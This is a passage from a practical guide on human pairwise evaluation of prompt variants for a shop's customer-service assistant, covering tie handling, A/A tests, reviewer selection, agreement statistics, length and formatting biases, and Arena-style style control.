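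A "both bad" option lets voters flag pairs in which neither reply is acceptable, but their standard for what is acceptable changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs of models that had not changed. They assume that a voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below the voter's quality threshold. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall mean of 17.1%. The share also rose among people who kept voting over time. Yet when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often as before.

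The voters wrote their own prompts, which could have become harder. But the rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, so harder prompts probably don't explain most of it. A rise in the shop's "both bad" rate between March and September may not mean the assistant got worse. Chen and colleagues removed most of the trend for individual models by subtracting the rise they saw on other unchanged models. The shop can do something similar by saving a few dozen old pairs and mixing them into every round.

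A "both bad" option also hides which of two bad replies is worse. It is better to ask reviewers to choose the better reply first and then say whether it is good enough to send.

On a graded scale, reviewers say whether a reply is slightly or much better. In the memory study, ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same side in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) where they had said "slightly better". With so few cases, the gap could be due to chance, but slight preferences are plausibly less stable.

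Strength of preference may not change the decision, though. For *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, reviewers used a five-point scale, but the researchers counted slight and strong preferences alike. Using the full scale didn't change how the models ranked, though the researchers found that it helped reviewers feel confident in their ratings. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), which describes an attempt to repeat a human evaluation of a tool that finds translation errors, recommends questions with few possible answers because they are easier to reproduce, and the shop needs only left, right and tie.

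### Ten pairs, several results

Here is what one reviewer might answer on ten messages when "both bad" is one of the buttons:

| Customer asks about | Short prompt's reply is on the | Reviewer's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parcel | right | right is better | short prompt wins |
| Opening hours | left | tie | tie |
| Returning worn shoes | left | left is better | short prompt wins |
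| Late refund | right | left is better | long prompt wins |
| Changing an address | right | right is better | short prompt wins |
| Discount code | left | both bad | both bad |
| Returning a sale item | left | right is better | long prompt wins |
| Delivery cost | right | tie | tie |
| Broken lamp | left | left is better | short prompt wins |
| Cancelling an order | right | tie | tie |

The short prompt has four wins, two losses, three ties and one "both bad". Its score depends on what the team does with the last four answers:

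| Treatment of ties and "both bad" | Calculation | Short prompt's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4 / 6 | 67% |
| Count each as half a win | (4 + 2) / 10 | 60% |
| Count them against the short prompt | 4 / 10 | 40% |

The market-research publication Quirk's also describes dividing the undecided answers in proportion to the decided ones. This is equivalent to leaving them out and again gives 67%, but the result then seems to rest on all ten answers.

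Only six of the ten answers name a winner, and if fair coin flips decided those six, the short prompt would win at least four about a third of the time. The team should report all four counts so readers can calculate whichever score they prefer.

### One question or several, and the reasons people give

People usually pick a winner when asked which output is better overall. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports ties in 10% of comparisons when people chose an overall winner, but in 65% when they judged trust, ethics and safety. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual set of human judgments for testing model judges, English-speaking reviewers rated 13.8% of pairs as ties for overall quality and 96.0% as ties for safety. A tie on safety may only mean that nothing in the conversation was likely to draw a harmful response from either model.

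Separate criteria show where the versions differ, but reviewers may interpret them differently. *PRIMEAPE* reports ties on naturalness in 95.1% of French pairs and 2.5% of Hindi pairs. The replies alone are unlikely to explain this gap. If one category of reviewers or messages at the shop produces nearly all the ties on a criterion, the team should check how those reviewers interpreted the question.

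The order of the questions matters when there are several. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, listeners gave an overall preference first. The researchers didn't let them change it after they saw the detailed criteria, to stop them from adjusting their first impression to fit the details. Cohere's reviewers instead scored each reply before choosing. That encourages careful reading, but customers don't score replies before reacting to them, so the shop should probably ask for the overall choice first.

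Reviewers' written reasons are useful for finding problems. Liip says reviewers' comments often reveal issues that its automatic evaluation misses. The reasons are less reliable as explanations of a choice. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI replies and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected reply as the one the participant had picked. Participants didn't report the swap in 91% of these cases, and many went on to praise the reply they had rejected.

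The page showed only one reply, so some people may just have forgotten which one they chose. Others didn't report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Still, if a reviewer writes that the short prompt's reply "explains the refund deadline", the team should check that it does.

### Trying the procedure on two identical systems

An *A/A test* compares a system with itself. The team generates two sets of replies with the old prompt, calls one of them "new", and runs the comparison as usual. The win rate should be close to 50%. With 100 decisive judgments, it will fall between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time. A result well outside that range suggests a fault, such as a program that mixes up left and right or a set of replies from the wrong model.

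If the tie rate is about the same in the A/A test and the real comparison (say, 30% and 29%), reviewers may see little more difference between replies from the two prompts than between two replies from the same prompt.

Food researchers call such pairs "placebo pairs". In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008), most people reported a preference between identical samples of chips, orange juice and cookies. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) warn in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* against treating the tie rate from identical samples as exact. One statistical test that did so gave too many false alarms unless the rate came from a very large sample. An A/A test with 30 pairs can reveal a broken program, but it gives only a rough estimate of the normal tie rate.

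Passing an A/A test doesn't show that reviewers are unbiased. Reviewers who always prefer longer replies will still split evenly between two sets of replies of similar length, and the bias will appear only in the real comparison.

The team can add a few *check items* with a known answer to find out whether reviewers are reading at all. For example, one reply could answer the customer while the other comes from a different conversation. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot replies, used a question with a verifiable answer as a filter. The memory study dropped 151 of its 972 main judgments because of failed checks, incomplete pairs or other odd behaviour. The shop should decide in advance how many failures disqualify a reviewer, or it may be tempted to exclude those who dislike the new prompt.

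### Writing the instructions after a pilot

*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) lists ill-defined guidelines for evaluators among the main causes of inconsistent human evaluation. But good guidelines are hard to write before seeing any replies.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine people with experience building language-model products grade a model's attempts to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. As they graded, participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes and reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first rejected any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns. The researchers call this *criteria drift*.

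One participant gave an answer a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, though they didn't think it was bad. Another said that everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The study was small, the sessions were short, and people graded single outputs rather than pairs. A general rise in standards may affect comparisons less, as the Arena votes suggest. But a reviewer who realises halfway through that invented refund deadlines matter more than friendliness will start choosing different winners.

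The shop's team should therefore write one page of draft instructions and have two or three people judge about 20 pairs from the development prompts. They then discuss where they disagreed and rewrite the instructions with examples from those pairs. The team shouldn't count the pilot judgments in the result, because people made them using the draft instructions. If it wants to use those pairs, reviewers have to judge them again.

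A pilot won't stop reviewers' standards from drifting, since later replies can always contain a mistake nobody had thought of. Reviewers should see the categories of messages in mixed order. Otherwise, a change in their standards could look like a difference between categories, such as complaints and deliveries. If a new kind of mistake turns up during the real comparison, the team should write it down, finish under the existing instructions and change them for the next round. If the mistake is too serious to ignore until then, the team has to change the instructions at once and have reviewers judge all the pairs again.

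## Choosing the reviewers

Which output reviewers prefer can depend on what they know about the subject and whether they have a stake in the result. Suppose a customer asks a shop, "I sent the boots back on Monday. When do I get my money?" The old prompt's reply gives the correct answer, up to 14 days, in the middle of two paragraphs about how refunds work. The new, shorter prompt's reply is one friendly sentence that promises the money within five days. A paid crowd worker who has never seen the refund policy will probably prefer the short reply. The customer may too, until five days pass without a refund. Someone from the returns desk can see at once that the short reply is wrong. The developer who shortened the prompt can see that too, but also recognises the reply and has spent a week hoping it will win, which may bias their choice.

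| Reviewers | What they notice | What they cost | How they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Broken output, ignored instructions, faults they can fix | Their own time | They know what changed and want it to work |
| Domain experts | Wrong facts, missing conditions | A lot, and there are few of them | They apply personal standards and may want more detail than customers do |
| Crowd workers | Clarity, tone, whether the reply fits the question | Little per judgment | They miss wrong facts, and may rush or ask a chatbot |
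| Users | Whether the reply helps with their own problem | Little money, but answers come slowly | They may not know that a reply is wrong, and may be polite to whoever asks |

Length and formatting sway all four groups, as the next section explains.

### Experts, crowd workers and users

Experts are worth paying for when a reply can be wrong in ways that only they would notice. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid five experts an average of $31 an hour to rank AI-written reports on computer science questions. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, so each of the three pairwise comparisons cost about $8. The shop's replies are much shorter, but even at one minute per pair, comparing 200 pairs would take someone from the returns desk more than three hours.

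Paying for experts doesn't ensure that they judge by the same standard. The instructions told them to go by their own preference, and one expert's rankings mostly followed how relevant and complete the reports were, while another gave much more weight to whether the cited sources supported the claims. Likewise, a returns manager may prefer a reply that lists every exception to the refund rule, but the customer with the boots would hate it.

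Crowd workers can judge whether a reply is clear, polite and on topic, but they can't check a refund deadline unless the team gives them the policy, and some read carelessly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers and language models with human coders on texts from 14 papers. The language models agreed with the coders more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14. Their mean agreement was 0.329, against 0.199 for the crowd, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those tasks were text annotation, so the gap may differ when people choose between two replies. Some workers may also paste the pair into a chatbot and submit its answer, in which case the team pays for a person's judgment and gets a model's. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) studies this problem for preference comparisons, among other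 tasks.

Users know best what they wanted to find out, but their answers become unreliable when the developer asks the questions. In *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 men in Bangalore who were either rickshaw drivers or university students. In the main experiment, each man watched the same video on two identical phones after the interviewer said that one phone used "my new player". The men were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's phone as the other one. When a foreign interviewer spoke to the rickshaw drivers through a translator, the ratio rose to five, and the drivers preferred the interviewer's video even when the researchers had visibly degraded it. Few developers differ so much in status from their users, but the shop should still let customers answer without the developer present and without being told which reply is new.

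### Developers who judge their own changes

Many comparisons during development never reach these reviewers. Practitioners in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) described making a small change to a prompt and then looking at a handful of outputs to get a rough sense of the effect. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) cites a study at Microsoft in which manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' effort.

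Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, and defend informal checks as a reasonable response to unpredictable systems. They also found that teams often collected evaluation data they couldn't use to improve their products, because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused a failure. Developers are useful reviewers because they can investigate the cause. A developer who sees a reply stop mid-sentence can check the length limit and fix it in a minute, whereas a crowd worker can only pick the other reply.

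A developer's choices become a problem when they also decide whether the change stays. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on animal behaviour research, lists four conditions that make an observer's bias more likely: an unclear definition of what to measure, something that is hard to perceive, a subjective judgment, and an observer with an interest in the result. A developer judging which of two nearly equal replies is "better" meets all four.

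The closest parallel comes from Harman International, a loudspeaker company. When Sean Olive joined and tried to introduce blind listening tests, some of the marketing, sales and engineering staff objected that their training made them immune to bias, as Olive (2009) recalls in *The Dishonesty of Sighted Listening Tests*. So Toole and Olive (1994), in *Hearing is Believing vs. Believing is Hearing*, had 40 employees rate four loudspeakers that were either hidden behind a screen or in full view with the brand, model and price announced. Two were large, expensive Harman models, the third was a small, cheap, plastic Harman system, and the fourth was a competitor's prestige product.

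In the most direct test, four experienced listeners rated the speakers both blind and in full view, from the same seats. When a screen hid the speakers, the ratings were close. In full view, the two big Harman speakers gained about as much as the rating scale's instructions called a moderate preference, while the plastic one fell slightly. The group was very small and always did the blind version first, but the larger experiment with separate groups showed a similar pattern. The competitor's speaker also gained in full view, so size and price influenced the ratings as well as loyalty to the company.

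Seeing the speakers also made people less sensitive to the sound. Their ratings changed a lot when the researchers moved the speakers around the room behind the screen, but hardly changed when the speakers were in full view. A developer who knows which reply is new may similarly overlook that the new prompt handles complaints worse than deliveries. Olive reports that experienced listeners gave more consistent ratings but were no less biased.

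Reviewers can prefer a version because it is labelled "new". In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in looks and in a label, "old" or "new". Up to 77% preferred the one labelled "new", though the typical figure was lower.

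Authorship labels also affect which text people choose. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people which of two passages, one written by a person and one by GPT-4, better matched a given style, such as Cockney. People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The difference between correct and swapped labels was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for language models acting as judges, so a developer should hide the labels from both human and model judges.

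None of these experiments tested a developer who had just spent a week on a prompt, but other sciences have studied researchers who hoped for a particular result. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) describes an early experiment in which students tested ordinary rats in a maze. Students who believed their rats came from clever stock recorded better performances than those who believed the opposite. Holman and colleagues also compared 83 matched pairs of blind and non-blind studies in evolutionary biology. Effects were about 27% larger in the non-blind studies, although the studies in a pair may have differed in other ways.

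The medical evidence is more mixed. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 47 studies in *The impact of blinding on trial results* and concluded that blinding has a modest effect. In trials that allowed a direct comparison of blinded and unblinded assessment, the odds ratio (a common measure of a treatment's effect) was about 14% more favourable without blinding. The effect depends heavily on what the assessor has to judge. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) reports a negligible difference when objective and subjective outcomes were pooled, but an odds ratio 36% more favourable without blinding for subjective yes-or-no outcomes. Choosing the better of two model replies is also a highly subjective judgement.

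Hiding the labels works less well with developers than with other reviewers, because developers know what to look for. If the change was an instruction to write "three sentences at most", they can tell from the first pair which output is which. Subtler differences in style can also be recognisable. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models which company's model had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, though no model got above 35% on texts from eight other developers. Those judges were models rather than people, and two prompts for one model should be harder to tell apart than two companies' models, but a developer who has read hundreds of outputs from both prompts may still recognise them.

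The developer should read as many pairs as possible to find faults, but leave the choices that decide the result to people who don't know what changed. They may notice two styles, but they can't easily tell which one the team hopes will win. A developer who works alone can swap comparisons with someone on another project. If that is impossible, it helps to wait a few days, shuffle the pairs and write down the reason for each choice before looking up which model produced which output.

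A team can also measure the bias with an A/A test. A colleague labels one reply in each of 40 pairs "new" at random and asks the developer to choose. An unbiased developer would pick the "new" reply in 28 or more pairs only about 1% of the time.

### When experts and crowd workers pick different winners

Reviewers with no stake in the result also disagree. *Whose Gold* (Jha, 2026) measured how much the choice of reviewer group matters, using MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between replies from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair.

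The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so there was often no expert majority. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The two groups still differed on 23.6% of these pairs, and on 9.2% they chose opposite winners. On a second dataset, which compared a benchmark's creators with recruited experts, the figure was 8.5% of 246 items.

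Jha calls the 9.2% a floor, since people probably agree more on easy pairs. But not all of the 9.2% comes from the difference between experts and crowds. Experts who disagree with each other half the time would presumably also reach some opposite verdicts if one pair of experts checked another.

Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Reversed judgments in opposite directions cancel out, so a win rate changes only by the difference between them. Suppose crowd workers judge 200 of the shop's pairs, with no ties, and the short prompt wins 104 of them, or 52%. The returns staff then judge the same pairs and reverse 18. If nine reversals favour each prompt, the win rate is still 52%. If 12 go against the short prompt and six favour it, it drops to 98 wins, or 49%, and the shop keeps the old prompt. If the short prompt had started with 140 wins, it would have kept a clear lead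 even with all 18 reversals against it.

Reversals don't cancel out on a single pair, so every one matters if the team trains on the choices or uses them to check a model judge pair by pair.

In Jha's data, switching from experts to crowd workers changed models' win rates with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The standard deviation for the gap between two models was larger, at 2.6 points, because their win rates can move in opposite directions. Jha calculates that models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of changing places, and that two prompts one point apart would change places about 35% of the time. The six models kept their order partly through luck, since two of them were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that at least one model would change rank in 28% of repetitions with six models, and in 86% with ten models spread over the same range.

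A developer who tries ten wordings of one prompt will usually see smaller gaps than these, so the winner will probably depend on who judges. These figures also come from thousands of judgments per model. With a few hundred, chance shifts the win rate more, as calculated in the section on sample sizes.

The choice of group also matters when a team checks a model judge against people. All three model judges that Jha tested agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Hwang and colleagues found a similar gap among experts. Their model judge matched experts' preferences 65.0% of the time on questions in or near the experts' fields, but 57.3% on questions the experts had written about topics they knew intimately. The samples were small (60 and 75 pairs) and the questions differed. Even so, a judge that agrees with the shop's office staff may disagree with its returns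 staff.

### Measuring agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of pairs on which two reviewers give the same answer. It can look high for a dull reason. If both reviewers nearly always pick the new prompt, they will agree on most pairs even if each chooses the exceptions at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here are two sets of 100 pairs, each judged by Ana and Ben with no ties:

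| | Both pick new | Only Ana picks new | Only Ben picks new | Both pick old | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt clearly ahead | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 68% | 0.375 |
| Close contest | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |

In the first row, Ana and Ben each pick the new prompt 80% of the time. By chance, they would both pick it in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both reject it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% of pairs. The low kappa means that they agree less well on which pairs are the exceptions. It doesn't weaken the overall result, since both reviewers clearly prefer the new prompt.

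Kappa also depends on how the team records the answers. Suppose a program randomises the order of the replies, and the team records "left" or "right" instead of "new" or "old". Ana and Ben will each pick the left reply about half the time, so chance agreement falls to about 50% and the first row's kappa rises to about 0.60, even though their choices are the same. A report should therefore also give the raw agreement and say how the team coded the answers.

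Published figures show how far the two measures can diverge. Itzhak and colleagues report that their model judges agreed on 78% of choices on average, with a kappa of 0.39. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, compared labels they had constructed for pairs of customer-service conversations with the majority view of three people. Raw agreement was lower, at 73.3%, but the corrected figure was higher, at 0.468. (They used Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also works with more than two reviewers and with missing answers.)

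Measured agreement between reviewers also depends on how ties are counted. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed 55.0% of the time when one expert calling a tie and another picking a winner counted as a disagreement, and 82.9% under a more lenient rule.

Low agreement between reviewers can be noise. The team can test for this by having each reviewer judge 30 of the same pairs again a week later. If a reviewer contradicts her own earlier choices about as often as she contradicts another reviewer's, the replies are probably too similar for either of them to judge reliably. Hwang and colleagues found that agreement rose substantially when they kept only three systems of clearly different quality. Even excellent reviewers will often have low agreement when they compare two versions of one prompt.

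If Ana is consistent with herself but disagrees with Ben, the team should ask both about the pairs they judged differently. Ana may have taken "help this customer" to mean giving correct information, while Ben took it to mean calming the customer down. Better instructions can fix that. Or they may understand the question the same way but disagree because Ana likes short replies and Ben wants reassurance. The shop's customers probably differ in taste like this too.

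### Majority vote or separate results

Researchers disagree about what to do with such differences. The usual practice is to have several people judge each pair and keep the majority's answer, as Chang and colleagues did with panels of three. This makes sense if there is a right answer and people sometimes miss it, because a majority makes fewer random errors than one person. It also gives the developer a single result to act on.

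Other researchers treat disagreement as information. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends this view to experts. It traces the view to Aroyo and Welty, who argued in 2015 that disagreement can reflect different readings rather than mistakes, and to Davani and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that majority votes can erase differences between annotators.

A majority vote can hide disagreement between groups of reviewers. Suppose three people judge each of the shop's pairs. Two are experienced online shoppers who always prefer the short reply, and the third, who has never shopped online before, always prefers the long one. The short-reply prompt wins 100% of pairs by majority vote and 67% of individual judgments. Splitting the results by experience shows that it wins every pair with the experienced shoppers and none with the new one. Only the split results suggest giving new customers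 longer replies.

Reporting results separately for each group of reviewers makes each win rate less certain, because it rests on fewer judgments. A team that looks at enough groups will also find one that prefers the new prompt, even if only by chance. The team still has to decide what to ship based on all the groups' results.

It makes sense for the shop to name a few groups of reviewers in advance, report each group's win rate, and combine the rates with weights that reflect its actual customers. Questions of fact shouldn't be settled by vote. If the returns desk says that a reply promises the wrong refund date, its judgment should stand however many crowd workers disagree.

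### Panel size, rotation and records

Three reviewers per pair cost three times as much as one and may improve accuracy only modestly (for the lawyers, from about 67% to 74% correct). A team that only needs a win rate usually learns more from new messages than from extra opinions on old ones. Several reviewers per pair are more useful when individual answers matter, as in training data or examples that will go into the instructions.

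Some pairs still need two reviewers so that the team can measure agreement. With 200 development prompts, one person could judge each of 150 pairs and two people could judge each of the other 50, for a total of 250 judgments, or 25 for each of ten reviewers. Fifty shared pairs give only a rough estimate of agreement. If the raw agreement is 80%, the true rate could easily be 70% or 90%, but the estimate is good enough to reveal a serious problem.

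Ten reviewers are much better than one person judging all 250 pairs, because a win rate from one person's judgments may only reflect that person's taste. The team should assign pairs to reviewers at random. If returns staff judged only the messages about returns and office staff judged the rest, the team couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the reviewers or the messages.

Between rounds, the team can replace about a third of the panel. Keeping the rest makes rounds easier to compare, and the new reviewers haven't yet learned to recognise the assistant's habits. Repeated use of one panel also causes overfitting, which a later section covers. The old pairs that the shop mixes into every round will show whether the new reviewers judge differently from the people they replaced.

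The team should save every judgment as a separate row, with a code for the reviewer, the reviewer's group, the pair, the order on screen, the answer and the time taken. Jha tried two further datasets and could use neither, because one had only one person per item and the other had kept only combined scores. With separate rows, the team can recalculate the win rate leaving out each reviewer in turn. If leaving out one person reverses the decision, the team needs more reviewers before it changes the prompt.

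## Finding and correcting what sways reviewers

Adding reviewers doesn't remove a preference they all share. Suppose the shop tries a variant whose prompt tells the assistant to be warm and explain every step. The variant wins 170 of 300 decisive comparisons, or 57%. But its replies are often twice as long as the baseline's, and many contain bulleted lists. The team wants to know whether reviewers chose these replies because they were more helpful or because they looked more thorough.

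### Length

People usually choose the longer answer. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people at a conference and online compare answers from assistants that AI agents had trained. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when more than 6.7 times as long. Some of the losing answers were too short to be useful (one assistant gave a fifth of its answers in under 150 characters), so not all of this preference is bias.

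Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes comparisons made inside an ordinary chat application. When one answer was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other, the longer one won 67% of the time and the shorter one won 20%. If ties account for the other 13%, the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner.

Extra length seems to matter most when answers are short. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a public comparison site run by the French government. Among answers shorter than the median of 691 tokens, a length advantage of one standard deviation went with 44.6% higher odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). That would raise the win rate in an even contest from 50% to 59%. Among longer answers, the same advantage went with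 only 6.3% higher odds, which would raise it to 51.5%. Most of the shop's replies are far shorter than 691 tokens, so length is likely to matter in the team's comparisons.

Experts also tend to pick longer answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied 26,804 blinded comparisons in which clinicians chose between medical answers. The winning answers were longer on average, yet clinicians found accuracy failures in about 50% of the longer answers and 24% of the shorter ones. Harder cases may have led to both longer answers and more mistakes, but length was not a sign of accuracy. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues also changed many of their choices when the weaker document was the longer one.

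### Bold type, lists and emoji

Formatting has a smaller effect than large differences in length, and it is hard to say which kind of formatting matters. On Compar:IA, when Zilinskas and colleagues looked at bold type alone, a one-standard-deviation increase was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when they controlled for headers, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% when they also controlled for length and several measures of language. In an even contest, these increases correspond to win rates of about 56%, 54% and 53%. The estimates for headers and lists shrank even more, because the same answers tend to have all these features. With the other formatting held fixed, emoji were associated with only 3.5% higher odds.

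Bold type was strongly associated with winning when people asked for advice, but not clearly so when they asked for a translation. The association was also much weaker in conversations with several turns. People may care less about formatting once they have read more, but Zilinskas and colleagues warn that users choose whether to continue, so single-turn and longer conversations may differ in other ways.

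A good system can lose votes because its answers lack formatting. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 model often answered in plain text. When Scale AI corrected for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth.

### Warm and confident wording

Arena had a language model label the tone of chatbot answers, then compared the labels with people's votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them. The very positive answers may have been better in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of tone. A positive tone can also turn into flattery, which is harder to detect in a single pair of answers.

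Confident wording is more dangerous because it can hide mistakes. The early demonstration is Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority, then asked crowd workers to mark factual errors. The researchers checked a sample of the answers carefully themselves:

| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowd workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
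|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowd workers marked the fewest in them. The workers marked errors at about a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive answers and at more than half of the researchers' rate in cautious ones.

These figures are rough. The researchers checked 300 answers across five instructions, so each percentage in the last column is based on a few dozen answers, and the people checking knew what they hoped to find. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Still, the gap between the two columns is large, and it widened as the answers became more assertive.

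In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. This makes sense, since a reader can see bad grammar but has to know or look up the right date to notice a wrong one.

Later work confirms that people often miss factual errors, even when the answers don't differ in tone. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had one model write two long factual answers to each question, then planted errors in one of them. On average, three non-expert reviewers called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the more factual answer in about 77% of the rest, or about 63% of all pairs.

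In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians chose the answer they considered less accurate in only 2.1% of comparisons. In another 37%, they gave both answers the same accuracy score, so something other than rated accuracy decided the choice.

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain slightly more of clinicians' preferences than accuracy and harmlessness do. But they count clarity and completeness as surface features, along with length, and a doctor has good reason to want a complete answer. An error the clinician doesn't notice is a bigger worry, because it affects neither the score nor the choice. Neither of these later studies varied how confident the answers sounded, so the 2023 experiment is still the more direct evidence about wording.

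### Position and waiting time

In recent studies, position on the screen has had little effect on people's choices between model answers. On Compar:IA, the first answer won 49.94% of decisive votes, though individual biases could cancel out, with some people favouring the left and others the right. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation in Indian languages, reviewers saw a tenth of the pairs again with the answers swapped and gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average.

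*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a dataset of human preferences, reports that reviewers favoured the second answer by 5.1%. They may have remembered the second answer better, or stronger models may have appeared second more often. A difference of this size could decide a close comparison between two prompts if the order weren't random.

Waiting time is easier to overlook. Scale AI showed both answers as the models produced them, and users tended to prefer the one that took longer to load. The company suspects that people take a delay as a sign of deeper thought, though slower models may also give better answers. The shop can keep loading time from swaying reviewers by waiting until both answers are complete and then showing them at the same time.

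### Why a model judge can't settle the matter

A team that suspects its reviewers of favouring long or well-formatted replies can't rely on a model judge for a neutral opinion, because model judges have similar biases, which vary from model to model.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five model judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted and one in plain prose. On 30 of these pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human reviewers chose it 57% of the time. Three of the five judges also favoured padded answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones.

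*PRIMEAPE* compares how strongly model judges and people favour longer answers. People often favoured them. In Hindi, for example, they chose the longer answer as more relevant 85.6% of the time. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while two small models favoured them about two points less than people did. When people called a tie and the model judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

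Evidence is mixed on whether the order of the answers sways judges. Soumik found almost no effect in any of the five judges, but on average the judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first answer in every language.

A model judge is more useful for checking facts. Findeis and colleagues found that, on the answers with planted errors, a simple GPT-4o judge picked the more factual answer 63% of the time by itself and 81% with a tool that looked up each claim on the web.

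### Style control

*Style control* is a statistical correction that estimates how often one system would beat another if their answers had the same length and formatting. It adds a few terms to the Bradley-Terry model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced it on Arena's leaderboard in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, and it has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

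The analyst first computes how much the two answers in each comparison differ in style. For length, Arena uses

z_length = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This makes the difference relative. A 20-token gap gives a difference of only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Arena does the same for the number of headers, list items and bold passages.

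The analyst then fits a regression that predicts the winner from the two systems and these differences:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

s = (β_A − β_B) + γ_length × z_length + γ_list × z_list + …

Each β is a system's strength, and each γ shows how strongly a style feature is associated with winning. Fitting the model finds the values that best predict the recorded votes. Setting every z to zero leaves only β_A − β_B, which gives the expected result for two answers of the same style.

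The shop's 300 comparisons can serve as an example. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they fall into three equal groups, and let z_list be 1 if only the variant's reply contains a list and 0 if the replies don't differ in this respect:

| Pairs | z_length | z_list | Variant wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length, no difference in lists | 0 | 0 | 48 of 100 |
| Variant's reply twice as long, no difference in lists | 1/3 | 0 | 57 of 100 |
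| Variant's reply twice as long, and only it has a list | 1/3 | 1 | 65 of 100 |

In each row, s is the natural logarithm of the variant's wins divided by its losses:

- The first row gives β_variant − β_baseline = ln(48/52) = −0.08.
- In the second row, s is ln(57/43) = 0.28. That is 0.36 more than in the first row, so γ_length is three times 0.36, or about 1.09.
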